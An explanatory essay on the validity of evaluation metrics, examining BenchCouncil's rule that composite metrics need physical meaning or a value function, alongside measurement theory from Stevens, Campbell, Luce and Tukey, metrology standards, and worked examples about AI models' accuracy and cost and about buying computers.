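# Must an evaluation metric be a base quantity or have physical meaning to be valid?

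## Quantities, metrics and validity

Evaluating a computer or an AI system produces numbers, such as the share of tasks a model solves or the money it costs to run. Evaluators often combine several of these numbers into one score to rank systems from best to worst. Researchers disagree about when such a score is valid. The computer scientist Jianfeng Zhan and colleagues at BenchCouncil, a benchmarking organisation, hold that a score built from other quantities must either have a physical meaning or follow from a stated function that expresses somebody's preferences. Psychologists and educational testers accept many scores that meet neither condition.

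Suppose that language model A solves 90% of the tasks in a test and costs 10 dollars a task, while model B solves 60% and costs 5 dollars a task. An evaluator who wants to rank them has to combine each model's success rate and cost, and needs a reason to choose one way of combining them over another.

The evaluator might subtract the dollars from the percentage points. Model A then gets 90 − 10 = 80 and model B gets 60 − 5 = 55, so A wins. But if the evaluator records the same costs in cents, A gets 90 − 1,000 = −910 and B gets 60 − 500 = −440, so B wins.

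*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) avoids this problem by dividing the cost of one attempt, C, by the probability R that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/R attempts on average to reach its first correct answer, so the expected cost is C/R. For model A that is 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.11 dollars, and for model B it is 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.33 dollars. In cents these are 1,111 and 833, and B is still cheaper.

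The result can also be described as dollars per correct answer, but how far that description holds depends on where the 90% comes from. Erol and colleagues define their measure for a single problem, whereas the 90% is an average over many. Model A might solve nine tasks in ten every time and fail the tenth every time. On the tenth task R is zero, so retrying is useless and the cost of a correct answer is infinite. The evaluator would still have spent 11.11 dollars per correct answer across the whole test, but that would no longer be the cost of getting any particular task right.

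Some evaluators report score and cost separately instead of merging them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, plots score against cost per task in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Its September 2026 post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000. Readers can decide for themselves how to weigh the score against the cost.

### Quantities, units and metrics

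*Quantities and units*, a chapter of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s standard vocabulary for metrology, the science of measurement, defines a quantity as a property of a phenomenon, body or substance whose magnitude can be expressed as a number together with a reference. The reference is usually a unit, which is a particular quantity adopted by convention for comparing others of the same kind. A rod's length can be given as 5.34 metres or 534 centimetres, because changing the unit changes the number but not the length.

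The reference can be a measurement procedure instead of a unit. For example, a laboratory finds the Rockwell C hardness of a piece of steel by following a prescribed test. ISO counts this hardness as a quantity even though it has no unit and only the order of its values is meaningful. Other quantities, such as counts and ratios of two quantities of the same kind, have the number one as their unit. Accuracy has the form of such a ratio, since it is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted.

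These definitions are official but not fully settled. Flater, Foxvog and Kacker (2024), in *A unified model of core metrological concepts*, describe years of argument in standards organisations over whether a quantity is primarily a mathematical entity or a physical one. A draft fourth edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), drops the word "magnitude" and defines quantities by the comparisons they allow, such as by ratio or by difference. After some deliberation, the drafters continued to count a property as a quantity even if it allows only ordering.

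A metric is a rule that turns the results of an evaluation into a number, though people often call the number itself a metric too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for running and scoring them, so that different systems face the same test. One benchmark can supply several metrics. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people without special training can solve, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry scored 24% at a computing cost of 20 cents a task. A composite metric is calculated from two or more other quantities or scores. One example would be the cost per solved puzzle, which is 20 cents divided by 0.24, or about 83 cents.

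Fields other than computing also use composite metrics. For example, a driving test that records distance and time and reports speed uses one, and nobody objects to it. In metrology, speed is a derived quantity, meaning an equation defines it from base quantities, here length divided by time. A base quantity is one that a system of quantities adopts without defining it in terms of the others. The International System of Quantities has seven: length, mass, time, electric current, thermodynamic temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity.

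The choice of these seven base quantities is a convention, though physicists have reasons for it. Flater and colleagues note that velocity could equally be a base quantity. "Base" therefore describes a quantity's place in a system, not whether it can be measured directly. Electrical resistance, for example, is not one of the seven. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Norman Campbell classed it as a fundamental magnitude because a laboratory can add resistances by connecting resistors in series, much as one adds lengths by laying rods end to end.

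Accuracy and money are not base quantities, but that alone does not settle what an evaluator may do with them. Physicists constantly calculate with derived quantities, which are not base quantities either. It also helps to ask how much of the arithmetic on the numbers corresponds to anything in the things measured.

### Four types of scale

Discussions of that question usually start from a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement, in the broadest sense, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale, and a scale's type depends on which changes one can make to all the numbers at once without losing the information they hold.

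| Scale type | What the numbers record | Permitted change of each number x | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one replacement | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any function that always increases with x | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences as well | ax + b, with a above zero | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Equal ratios as well | ax, with a above zero | Temperature in kelvin, length |

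Temperature is the standard illustration of the two lower rows. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, a change of the form ax + b. Temperatures of 0, 30 and 60 degrees Celsius become 32, 86 and 140 degrees Fahrenheit. The two steps remain equal, at 30 degrees each in Celsius and 54 each in Fahrenheit. The ratios change, since 60 is twice 30 but 140 is only about 1.6 times 86. The zero of each scale is a convention, so "twice as hot" has no fixed meaning on either. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and 30 and 60 degrees Celsius are about 303 and 333 kelvin, so the warmer temperature is about 10% higher. Changing the unit only multiplies every value by the same number, so this percentage stays the same.

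Measurement theorists call a statement meaningful if its truth does not change under any permitted change of scale. In this technical sense, "the second step was as large as the first" is meaningful for Celsius temperatures, but "this is twice as hot as that" is not. Everybody understands the second statement, but its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

The same test applies to averages. Suppose a grader marks answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and the marks record only order. One model's two answers get 1 and 5, an average of 3. Another's get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5, so the first model leads. If the grader instead writes the five marks as 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the order is the same, but the averages become 5 and 6.5, and the second model leads. Stevens concluded that, strictly, nobody should average ordinal numbers, but he conceded that psychologists did it all the time, often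 with fruitful results. He thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose.

Model A's dollar figure is on a ratio scale, because zero dollars is no money and converting to cents multiplies every amount by 100. Its accuracy is harder to classify. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, note that percentages have a limit at both ends and so fit none of the four types well. Stevens later added absolute scales for counts and probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as allowing no change of the numbers. An accuracy of 90% fits there as a share of tasks solved, but if someone reads it as a level of ability, it may be only ordinal, since nothing guarantees that going from 50% to 60% takes as much added ability as going from 80% to 90%. The scale type therefore depends on which property the reader has in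 mind as well as on the numbers.

### What "valid" can mean

People who call a metric valid may mean any of four things, and a metric can be valid in one sense but not another.

The narrowest claim is that the comparisons people draw from the metric are meaningful in the technical sense. Subtracting dollars from percentage points failed here because converting dollars to cents changed the winner. An evaluator can repair the calculation by fixing an exchange rate, say one percentage point for each dollar. The equivalent rate in cents is a hundredth of a point for each cent, so model A scores 80 either way. This makes the arithmetic legitimate, but the evaluator chose the rate, and another evaluator with a bigger budget could choose a different one.

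A number can be calculated correctly and still fail to measure the property it is named after. Suppose the test is labeled "reasoning" and model A's training data included most of the answers. The 90% is then a correct count of tasks solved but a poor measure of reasoning. Psychologists call the property a test is intended to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a measure of that construct. Theories disagree about what that evidence must look like.

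Whether a test's scores predict an outcome is a separate question from what they measure. A company may care only about how many customer requests a model will resolve next month. If scores on the test have correlated with that number across many models, the company can use them as a forecast, whatever they measure. A model's release date might predict it nearly as well if newer models are generally better, even though a date doesn't measure reasoning. Conversely, an accurate measure of one ability may be a poor predictor of performance in a job that mostly requires other abilities.

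Finally, someone who calls a metric valid may mean that it suits a decision. Model B costs 8.33 dollars per correct answer and model A costs 11.11, so B is the better buy for a user who can recognise a wrong answer at no cost and try again. Another user may have only one attempt at each task and lose 100 dollars whenever the answer is wrong. Model A then costs this user an average of 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 dollars a task, and model B costs 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 45. The two models cost the same when a wrong answer costs about 16.67 dollars, and above that A is cheaper. The cost per correct answer is calculated correctly, but it suits the decision of the user who can retry, not that of the user with one attempt.

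Statisticians and measurement theorists have argued for decades about how useful a calculation can be when the data's scale type does not permit it. Velleman and Wilkinson retell a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord about a professor who sells football numbers and is accused of giving first-year students unusually low ones. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway to test whether they are too low for chance to explain. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the story, along with much practical experience, to argue that scale types should not dictate statistical methods, since calculations that Stevens's rules forbid have often helped people make decisions. Many measurement theorists maintain that scale type must constrain the choice of method. Lord's story may be weaker evidence against them than it looks, because the accusation is about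 the size of the numbers. For that question the numbers are more than labels, and swapping them around would destroy the relevant information.

The dispute over BenchCouncil's rule depends partly on which of these claims people mean when they call a metric valid. An engineer who complains that "90 minus 10" has no unit is objecting to the arithmetic. A manager who replies that models chosen by the score have been good three years in a row is defending its predictions, or its use in purchasing, and both people may be right.

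## The rule that a metric needs physical meaning or a value function

BenchCouncil's rule about metrics comes from *Evaluatology*, in which Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to found a general science of evaluation, with the same principles for processors, drugs, social policies and anything else that people test and compare. Under the first of their five axioms, a composite metric "either carries inherent physical significance or is solely dictated by the value function". A value function turns several measured quantities into one number that expresses the preferences of a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in the thing under evaluation or some responsibility for it.

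### Buying a computer

The paper's main example is an organisation that wants to buy a computer. It could look up each machine's weight and power consumption, but it would learn little about how well the machine will do the organisation's work. So it runs its own applications on every candidate and records how long each run takes and how much energy it uses. One machine may be faster while another uses less energy, so the organisation needs a function that maps the recorded data to one or several composite metrics. It can then pick a reference machine and compare the others with it.

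The paper gives no figures for this example, so the ones here are invented. Suppose computer A finishes the work in 100 seconds and uses 20 kilojoules of energy, while computer B takes 80 seconds and uses 28 kilojoules. Dividing energy by time gives the average power, which is 200 watts for A and 350 watts for B. Power has a physical meaning whatever the organisation wants, so it satisfies the first half of the axiom. But it is a poor guide to the purchase, because a third computer that took 200 seconds and used 20 kilojoules would have the lowest power, 100 watts, despite being just a slower version of A.

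The organisation could instead decide how many extra seconds of waiting it would accept to save one kilojoule. If it would accept one second, its value function is the time in seconds plus the energy in kilojoules. A then scores 120 and B scores 108, so B wins because lower is better. If it would accept three seconds, each kilojoule counts three times, and A wins with 160 to B's 164. The two computers tie at a rate of 2.5. The organisation can't find the right rate by measuring the computers further, because the rate depends on its own preferences, and the value function that expresses them determines how the measurements combine into a score.

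### How the axiom changed in 2025

In the monograph *Evaluatology*, which shares its main title with the paper, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) restate the first axiom in terms of effects. An effect is a difference that one object makes to another, and a derived effect is what that difference does to something or someone else. For example, a drug's effect is the change in a patient, and its derived effects include what the change means for the patient's family or the hospital. Under the restated axiom, any evaluation outcome reveals an effect or a derived effect, and it still either has inherent physical significance or depends solely on the value function.

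The rule now also lists what a metric can be: a base quantity, another quantity with physical significance, or a combination of base quantities and other quantities. The 2024 axiom covered only composites, so it did not cover a plain running time.

They sort these metrics into two categories. Some have physical significance and measure a change in the thing that the evaluated object acts on directly, such as the running time of a computer with a new processor. Others measure derived effects on stakeholders, using a value function to combine several changes into a composite that need not have physical meaning. In a variant of the purchase example, a faster processor earns its owner more money but uses more electricity, and its value to the owner depends on the owner's finances and expected revenue.

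### From true values to a test of validity

The first axiom, as worded in 2024, describes what composite metrics are. Zhan and colleagues go further when they discuss benchmark design, using that description as a test that a metric can fail. They give three criteria and call a metric invalid if it does not meet them. The metric should be a base quantity, represent another quantity with inherent physical significance, or be a composite that a value function explicitly defines. They do not write "or" between the criteria, but the list makes sense only as a set of alternatives, since a base quantity is not a composite.

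The best support for the test is an argument about true values, which they give mainly under their second axiom. Reconstructed step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A measurable property has a true value that does not depend on any observer, even though a measurement may only approximate it.
2. If the evaluator fully specifies the object and the conditions of the test, the quantities in the test therefore have true values.
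3. A definite function gives exactly one output for each set of inputs.
4. A composite that a definite function calculates from those quantities therefore has a true value too.
5. If a composite has neither a physical meaning nor a definite function behind it, nothing fixes its true value.

The authors do not explicitly state the last step, but without it the argument gives no reason why a metric should fail. They present the second and fourth steps as reasonable assumptions and do not claim to prove them.

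In the example, the organisation has to hold the programs, their input data, the operating system and much else constant, or "the running time of computer A" will not refer to a single quantity. Once it has done this and chosen a rate of three seconds per kilojoule, computer A's score is 160 and any other answer is wrong. This is an improvement over a score that depends on who calculates it.

Steps 1 to 4 establish that A's score has a true value, but not that the function is the right one or that it measures its construct. The rates of one second and three seconds both give each computer a definite score, yet they rank the two computers in opposite orders. The organisation could also label its score "reliability", and 160 would still be the correct result of the calculation, although neither time nor energy shows how often a computer breaks down.

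Zhan and colleagues also use "validity" in a statistical sense. Evaluators usually test a sample of tasks under simplified conditions, and an outcome is valid in this sense to the degree that it supports an inference about the full, real-world setting. In one of their examples, one processor is 1.3 times as fast as another in simulation. The ratio of the simulated result to the real one is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9. If that ratio is 1.6, the real speedup is 1.3 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.8, so the processor that looked faster is slower.

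This error would pass the three criteria, because running time is a base quantity and the comparison divides one time by another. The statistical check is therefore a useful addition, but it tests only whether a quantity would be about the same outside the test, not whether the quantity is named correctly. The mislabelled reliability score could pass with a very narrow confidence interval.

### Agreement among evaluators

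Besides the axiom, Zhan and colleagues call it crucial to make the value function the consensus of the community of evaluators. They write that a composite metric gains wide acceptance only if that community embraces it. But agreement is not one of their three criteria, so an explicit function that only one buyer uses would pass. They also observe that stakeholders often have different concerns, so evaluators commonly propose several value functions, and they advise evaluators to consult the stakeholders before choosing one.

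Agreement matters much less for a private purchase than for a public ranking. An organisation that buys a computer for itself does not need other evaluators to accept its rate of three seconds per kilojoule, because their approval would not make the rate suit it any better. A public benchmark has many readers with different needs, and they could not compare the published scores if every laboratory applied its own rate.

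A common function solves that problem and makes the scores comparable, but it may misrepresent some of the people who rely on it. Suppose half the readers would wait one second to save a kilojoule, the other half would wait three, and the community agrees on two. If computer A then scores 140 and computer B scores 136, B's lower score ranks it first for everybody, including the readers who would be better off with A.

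It is hard to tell how widely the axiom is accepted. The journal version of the 2024 paper appeared in BenchCouncil's own *Transactions on Benchmarks, Standards and Evaluations*, where Zhan is co-editor-in-chief. A limited search found no published reply to the axiom, only BenchCouncil's own pages, catalogue records and reposts.

### Three readings of the rule

Zhan and colleagues clearly don't intend the rule to allow only base quantities, since two of their three criteria admit other metrics. On that strict reading, running time would be valid because time is a base quantity, but energy would not, because physicists define it through mass, length and time. Half of the organisation's data would then be invalid before anyone had combined anything.

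A middle reading requires a metric to have independent significance, meaning that the number represents a property of the world that does not depend on anyone's preferences. Energy and average power meet this requirement, but the organisation's purchase score does not. This reading usefully separates what the computers do from what the buyer wants. But to apply it, an evaluator must know which numbers have independent significance, and the 2024 paper does not define "physical significance".

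The share of tasks that an AI model solves is a borderline case. The number of answers that match the answer key doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the share is not a physical property in the way that energy is. BenchCouncil's later terminology covers it. In *总要告一段落*, a preface to the Chinese edition of the monograph, Zhan (2026) extends metrology to "behaviour quantities" such as accuracy and safety, alongside "structure quantities" such as length and weight. This is easy to accept for accuracy, because the procedure for counting correct answers is plain. Safety can be a quantity in ISO's sense only after somebody specifies a procedure, including which failures count and whether some count more than others. Those choices can reintroduce the preferences that the middle reading was supposed to exclude.

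Under the permissive reading, any composite with an explicitly stated function qualifies. This reading fits the third criterion best, and Zhan and colleagues' own practice supports it. In a table of processor benchmarks, they list formulas under "value function" that contain nothing recognisable as a stakeholder's preference. The formula for SPEC CPU, a widely used suite of test programs, averages a machine's speed relative to a reference machine. For PARSEC, another suite, the value function is just the running time.

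If any stated value function satisfies the rule, the rule excludes very little. Subtracting dollars from percentage points gives a valid metric once the evaluator states the formula. So does subtracting cents, even though the two metrics can rank the same models in opposite orders. An evaluator could also try a hundred functions, keep the one under which a favoured product wins, and still satisfy the rule by publishing that function in full.

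*Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) describes how van Rijsbergen used axioms from measurement theory in 1974 to analyse ways of merging two scores into one. The axioms imply, for example, that a system which improves on both scores must also improve on the combined score. This condition would rule out some foolish formulas, but an unlimited number of functions satisfy the axioms.

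The ordinary average and the F-measure are both explicit functions that satisfy the axioms, but they can rank systems differently. The F-measure, in its usual form, is twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum. Suppose one system scores 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.55 on both. The average puts the first system ahead, 0.6 to 0.55, while the F-measure puts the second ahead, 0.55 to 0.45. The evaluator therefore has to choose between the two functions on other grounds.

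Even the permissive reading rules out a reviewer's "8 out of 10" with no stated method, or a ranking with secret weights. It also rules out something that Zhan and colleagues allow in their own example, where the organisation may express its preferences through an "explicit or implicit function". The third criterion requires an explicit function, so a manager who looks at the data and picks computer B by feel may make an excellent decision without having a valid metric.

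The paper's description of value functions sets two further limits, which matter more than explicitness if taken seriously. One is that a value function maps from base quantities and other quantities with physical meaning. By that description, an average of graders' marks from 1 to 5 fails however clearly the evaluator states the formula, because the marks are not quantities of that kind. Many questionnaire scores and human ratings of AI systems would also fail. If such marks can count as behaviour quantities, this limit largely disappears.

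The other limit is that the function should capture a stakeholder's concerns. Multiplying a computer's running time by its serial number is an explicit calculation, but presumably nobody cares about the result. To enforce this limit, an evaluator would have to compare the function with choices the stakeholder makes or would make on reflection, and the stakeholder's preferences would have to be consistent enough for some function to fit them. Publishing an explicit formula helps because other people can check it against those choices and object to it, but only that check gives a reason to believe the formula represents anyone's concerns.

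### Preferences or objective effects

BenchCouncil's position on whether evaluation is subjective has changed. In the 2024 paper, Zhan and colleagues describe measurement results as objective but say evaluation results have "a certain degree of subjectivity", for instance because somebody has to formulate the value function.

In *What are the Contributions of This Book*, the opening chapter of the 2025 monograph, Zhan treats subjectivity as a defect to remove. The evaluation theorist Michael Scriven defined evaluation as determining the merit, worth or value of things, and many others followed him. Zhan objects that all three terms are inherently subjective because people interpret them differently. He instead defines an object's value as its derived effect on a stakeholder, and holds that effects and derived effects are both objective.

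The two positions are partly compatible. Suppose an organisation that buys computer B instead of A earns 500 dollars more a year and pays 100 dollars more for electricity. An accountant can check that it is 400 dollars better off. A smaller organisation with less work might gain only 50 dollars. The computer's value then differs between stakeholders, but it isn't a matter of opinion for either of them.

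But suppose computer B is also noisier, and the staff dislike the noise. The accounts do not show how many dollars a quiet office is worth. A manager has to decide that, and another manager could reasonably decide differently. Zhan allows for this by describing stakeholders as free to choose and letting them base a value function on the effects. Each effect may be objective while the weights in the function are not.

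Defining value as an effect also means that a value function can be wrong about what the computer does for the organisation. It might predict a gain of 400 dollars when the real gain is 50. If the function only expresses a preference, the organisation can hardly be mistaken about its rate of three seconds per kilojoule, unless it misjudges what it wants. The 2025 axiom still says that the value function alone can dictate an outcome, which fits badly with defining value as an effect, because the real gain is 50 dollars whatever function the organisation has written down.

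True values also become harder to establish. In the monograph's version of the second axiom, an effect has a true outcome only when the evaluator knows the whole system in which it occurs. The evaluator must have identified everything relevant that acts on the affected object and be able to measure or test each one's contribution. Otherwise, Zhan and colleagues call the effect undefined. A laboratory can nearly meet this condition for a program's running time, but an organisation's yearly earnings also depend on customers, competitors and staff, so the computer's contribution to them will often be undefined. The purchase score from 2024, time plus three times energy, avoids this problem because it needs only the two measurements and the rate.

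In *本书的贡献*, the opening chapter of the 2026 Chinese edition, Zhan moves value still closer to measurement. The chapter introduces the term "value quantity" (价值量) and describes evaluation in the traditional sense as the science of defining such quantities, realising them and assigning numbers to them. Value is now comparative, defined as the effect on stakeholders of the difference between what one object does and what other objects do. Computer B therefore has no value on its own. It saves 20 seconds compared with computer A and 120 seconds compared with the 200-second machine, so its value depends on which one the organisation would otherwise have bought. This refinement is sensible for a purchasing decision.

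In the same edition, Zhan replies to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that measurement also compares a thing with a reference, and since people regard measurement as objective, comparison cannot be what makes evaluation subjective. This is convincing about comparison, since two people with the same ruler will agree on which of two desks is longer, and two evaluators with the same reference machine can agree on which computer is faster. But the difficulty in the purchase example comes from the rate at which the organisation trades seconds for kilojoules, which neither a ruler nor a reference machine determines.

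## What physics requires of a quantity

Read strictly, BenchCouncil's rule allows a computer's running time as a metric but not the energy it uses, because time is a base quantity and energy is not. Physicists would find this absurd, since they rely on energy as much as on time. Their own standards for what counts as a quantity concern how the numbers relate to the things measured.

### Why base quantities are no test of validity

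The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012) calls base quantities a "conventionally chosen" subset of a system of quantities. Any two of length, time and speed can be base quantities, but not all three, because each can be defined by an equation in the other two.

Physicists usually choose length and time as base quantities. Suppose a country chose speed and time instead, and defined length as speed multiplied by time. A van that covers 100 kilometres in two hours would still average 50 kilometres an hour, and its instruments would work as before. But if only base quantities were valid, then under the usual system distance would be valid and speed would not, and under the new system the reverse would be true. A test of validity should not depend on a choice that changes nothing about the van or its instruments.

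The International System of Units (SI) supplies the units for these quantities. According to the ninth edition of the SI Brochure, the system's official description, the choice of base units "was never unique" and developed historically (NIST 2019, American English version).

That edition also made the distinction between base and derived units unnecessary in principle. Earlier editions started from seven base units and built all the others from them. The ninth edition defines every unit, base or derived, from seven constants with exact fixed values, including the speed of light and the Planck constant. The speed of light is exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, so a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The definition of the metre, the unit of a base quantity, therefore depends on a speed, which is a derived quantity. The metrologists kept the old distinction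 because it is useful and well established.

A base-quantity test would also give odd results outside physics. OIML notes that ordinal quantities such as Rockwell C hardness usually belong to no system of quantities, because only empirical relations connect them with other quantities. Hardness would therefore fail the test, although steelmakers depend on it. OIML also allows counts of entities to be base quantities in any system, so the test would accept the number of red cars that pass a window but reject the energy that a power station delivers.

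A unit does not identify a quantity, so even the weaker test of requiring a recognised physical unit would not establish which quantity a metric measures. Heat capacity and entropy are both measured in joules per kelvin, and the ampere is the unit of both electric current, a base quantity, and magnetomotive force, a derived one. NIST therefore warns against specifying a quantity by its unit alone.

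### Measurement by addition

The physicist Norman Campbell, who classed electrical resistance as fundamental, had a more demanding standard. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) divides it into two requirements.

The objects must first have a consistent order. If A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A must be greater than C, and two equal objects must compare in the same way with every third object. Mineralogists rank hardness by checking which mineral scratches which, but this ranking fails the second condition because some pairs of minerals cannot scratch each other and still differ in their power to scratch a third. Campbell therefore denied that hardness in this sense is a magnitude.

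The second requirement is a physical way to add objects. With a pair of scales, a person can call the weight of any stone 1 and then find another stone that balances it. An object that balances both stones together gets the number 2, an object that balances two objects of weight 2 gets 4, and so on. For the numbers to make sense, adding a stone must always increase the weight, the order and grouping of the stones must not matter, and swapping a stone for its equal must change nothing. Once the first stone is chosen, experiment determines all the other numbers, and a person can use the scales to check whether one object is twice as heavy as another.

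Campbell called this fundamental measurement. Density cannot be measured this way, because pouring one litre of water into another gives two litres with the same density. Physicists measure density by dividing mass by volume, which Campbell called derived measurement. It depends on the law that, at a given temperature and pressure, every sample of pure water has the same ratio of mass to volume. Dividing a shopper's weight by the price of the shopping also gives a number, but no law keeps it constant from one trip to the next.

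Campbell's division does not match the one in the SI, although both use the word "derived".

| Quantity | In the SI | For Campbell |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Base | Fundamental |
| Volume | Derived | Fundamental |
| Temperature | Base | Derived |
| Density | Derived | Derived |

Campbell's categories are not permanent either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a derived magnitude becomes fundamental when someone discovers a suitable way of adding it. The evidence for a quantity's arithmetic is a better guide to validity than how the quantity is classified.

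### The quarrel over sensations

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. Allan Ferguson, the physicist who chaired the committee, had described the problem in Nature (1932) just before the association met to discuss it.

The problem went back to Ernst Weber's observation that a skilled observer who could just tell 29 ounces from 30 could also just tell 29 drams from 30, although a dram is much lighter than an ounce. Over a limited range, the smallest noticeable increase is therefore a fixed proportion of the weight. At that rate, it takes about 20 such increases to double a weight of 100 grams and about 20 more to double it again.

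Gustav Fechner assumed that each just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. If so, each doubling of the weight also adds a fixed amount, and sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus: S − S₀ = k log(R/R₀), where S is the sensation, R is the stimulus, S₀ and R₀ are their values at a chosen starting point, and k is a constant. Fechner's assumption does not follow from Weber's experiments, which show only which differences people notice.

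Critics such as William James objected that a sensation has no parts, since a feeling of pink is not a portion of a feeling of scarlet. Lewis Richardson parodied this kind of argument by saying that one mountain cannot be twice as high as another because nobody can subtract the second from the first and climb the remainder. Ferguson added that physicists measure density and temperature, which also do not add up as lengths do.

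Campbell had a good answer to Ferguson's point. Density depends on a law, whereas no regularity that psychologists had found was universal enough to count as one. He thought they had only ranked sensations, and a ranking alone does not justify sums or ratios.

The committee never agreed. Stevens recalls that its members debated for seven years and differed mainly over what "measurement" means. In the interim report of 1938, one member complained that the others "came out by that same door as they went in". J. Guild, in Reese's view the most extreme critic, argued that extending the word "measurement" to sensations "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". The final report of 1940 allowed that new facts might change some members' minds, but said that no experimental method then in general use could establish such facts.

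Campbell asked why psychologists did not accept that numerical estimates of loudness could not be a basis for measurement. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens's retort that Campbell might as well have asked why the psychologist does not "give up and go quietly off to limbo". Stevens instead widened the definition of measurement and asked which type of scale a set of numbers forms. This usefully let psychologists say what conclusions their numbers could support. But a wider definition provides no evidence that two steps in loudness are equal, and on that point Guild's complaint was fair.

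### Luce and Tukey's answer

In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that a researcher can sometimes establish equal steps without adding objects together, by studying how two attributes jointly affect a third. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe the wider programme as an attempt to understand which observations people can usefully recode as familiar mathematical structures.

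Suppose a listener hears nine tones, one for each combination of three physical intensities and three frequencies, and ranks them from 1 (quietest) to 9 (loudest). A researcher wants to know whether loudness could be the sum of a contribution from intensity and one from frequency. The table gives invented rankings for two listeners.

| Intensity | Listener 1: low frequency (x) | Listener 1: middle (y) | Listener 1: high (z) | Listener 2: low frequency (x) | Listener 2: middle (y) | Listener 2: high (z) |
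|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium (b) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Strong (c) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Write (a, y) for the loudness of the tone with intensity a and frequency y. The crucial condition, double cancellation, applies to any three intensities and any three frequencies, taken in any order:

If (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x).

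If loudness is a sum, the first comparison means that a + y ≥ b + x and the second that b + z ≥ c + y, where each letter now stands for a contribution to the sum. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and y gives a + z ≥ c + x.

Listener 1 satisfies the condition, since 3 is above 2, 8 is above 6, and 7 is above 4. Contributions of 0, 2 and 4 for the intensities and 0, 3 and 8 for the frequencies reproduce the whole ranking. For listener 2, both premises hold, since 3 is above 2 and 8 is above 7, but the conclusion fails because 4 is below 6. No contributions can produce this ranking, even though loudness rises steadily with both intensity and frequency.

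Satisfying the condition on such a small table is weak evidence. There are 42 ways to rank nine tones without ties so that loudness rises along every row and column, and 36 of them satisfy the condition, so a ranking picked at random from the 42 would pass 86% of the time. The contributions are also not unique, since the frequencies could be assigned 0, 3 and 9 instead of 0, 3 and 8. Luce and Tukey needed further conditions, which are roughly that the levels are fine enough for a change in one attribute to offset any change in the other, and that no difference is infinitely large compared with another. When all these conditions hold, the contributions form interval scales with a common unit.

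Conjoint measurement, as they called the method, refutes the idea that only physical addition can justify arithmetic, but it does not show that sensations are quantities. The psychologist Joel Michell has raised this problem for psychology in general since the 1990s. On his view, measuring means discovering ratios that already exist between magnitudes, so researchers must first find out whether an attribute has the structure that makes such ratios possible. That is an empirical question, and Michell objects that psychologists have usually assumed the answer and gone on to build scales.

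The objection is strong against anyone who treats equal steps in a score as equal steps in an ability. But it is hard to apply, because people give inconsistent answers and a single reversal may be a mistake. Researchers therefore need a statistical rule, set in advance, for telling errors from real violations. Otherwise they could dismiss every failure as noise. The objection also has less force when nobody uses the differences or ratios between scores. A company that wants to know which of two tones its customers find louder needs only their order.

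### How temperature became a quantity

Early thermometers gave a repeatable order from colder to hotter, but nobody knew whether equal distances on the tube meant equal differences in temperature. Physicists used temperature anyway, and they would probably never have worked out its structure if they hadn't.

Suppose a maker marks 0 on a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer in melting ice, marks 100 on both in a bath as hot as boiling water, and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. In the same warm bath, one might show 50 and the other 44, because the ratio between the liquids' expansion rates changes with temperature. To find out which liquid expands evenly, the maker would need a thermometer already known to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly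 until somebody chooses one as the standard.

Theory later made the choice of scale far less arbitrary. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale based on the theory of heat engines rather than on the behavior of a particular substance. In its later form, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives off at the lower one. For example, an ideal engine running between 400 and 300 kelvin that takes in 400 joules gives off 300 and does 100 joules of work. So "a third hotter" has a physical meaning on this scale that it lacked on the mercury scale. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so laboratories approximate the scale with gas thermometers and other instruments, using theory to correct their errors.

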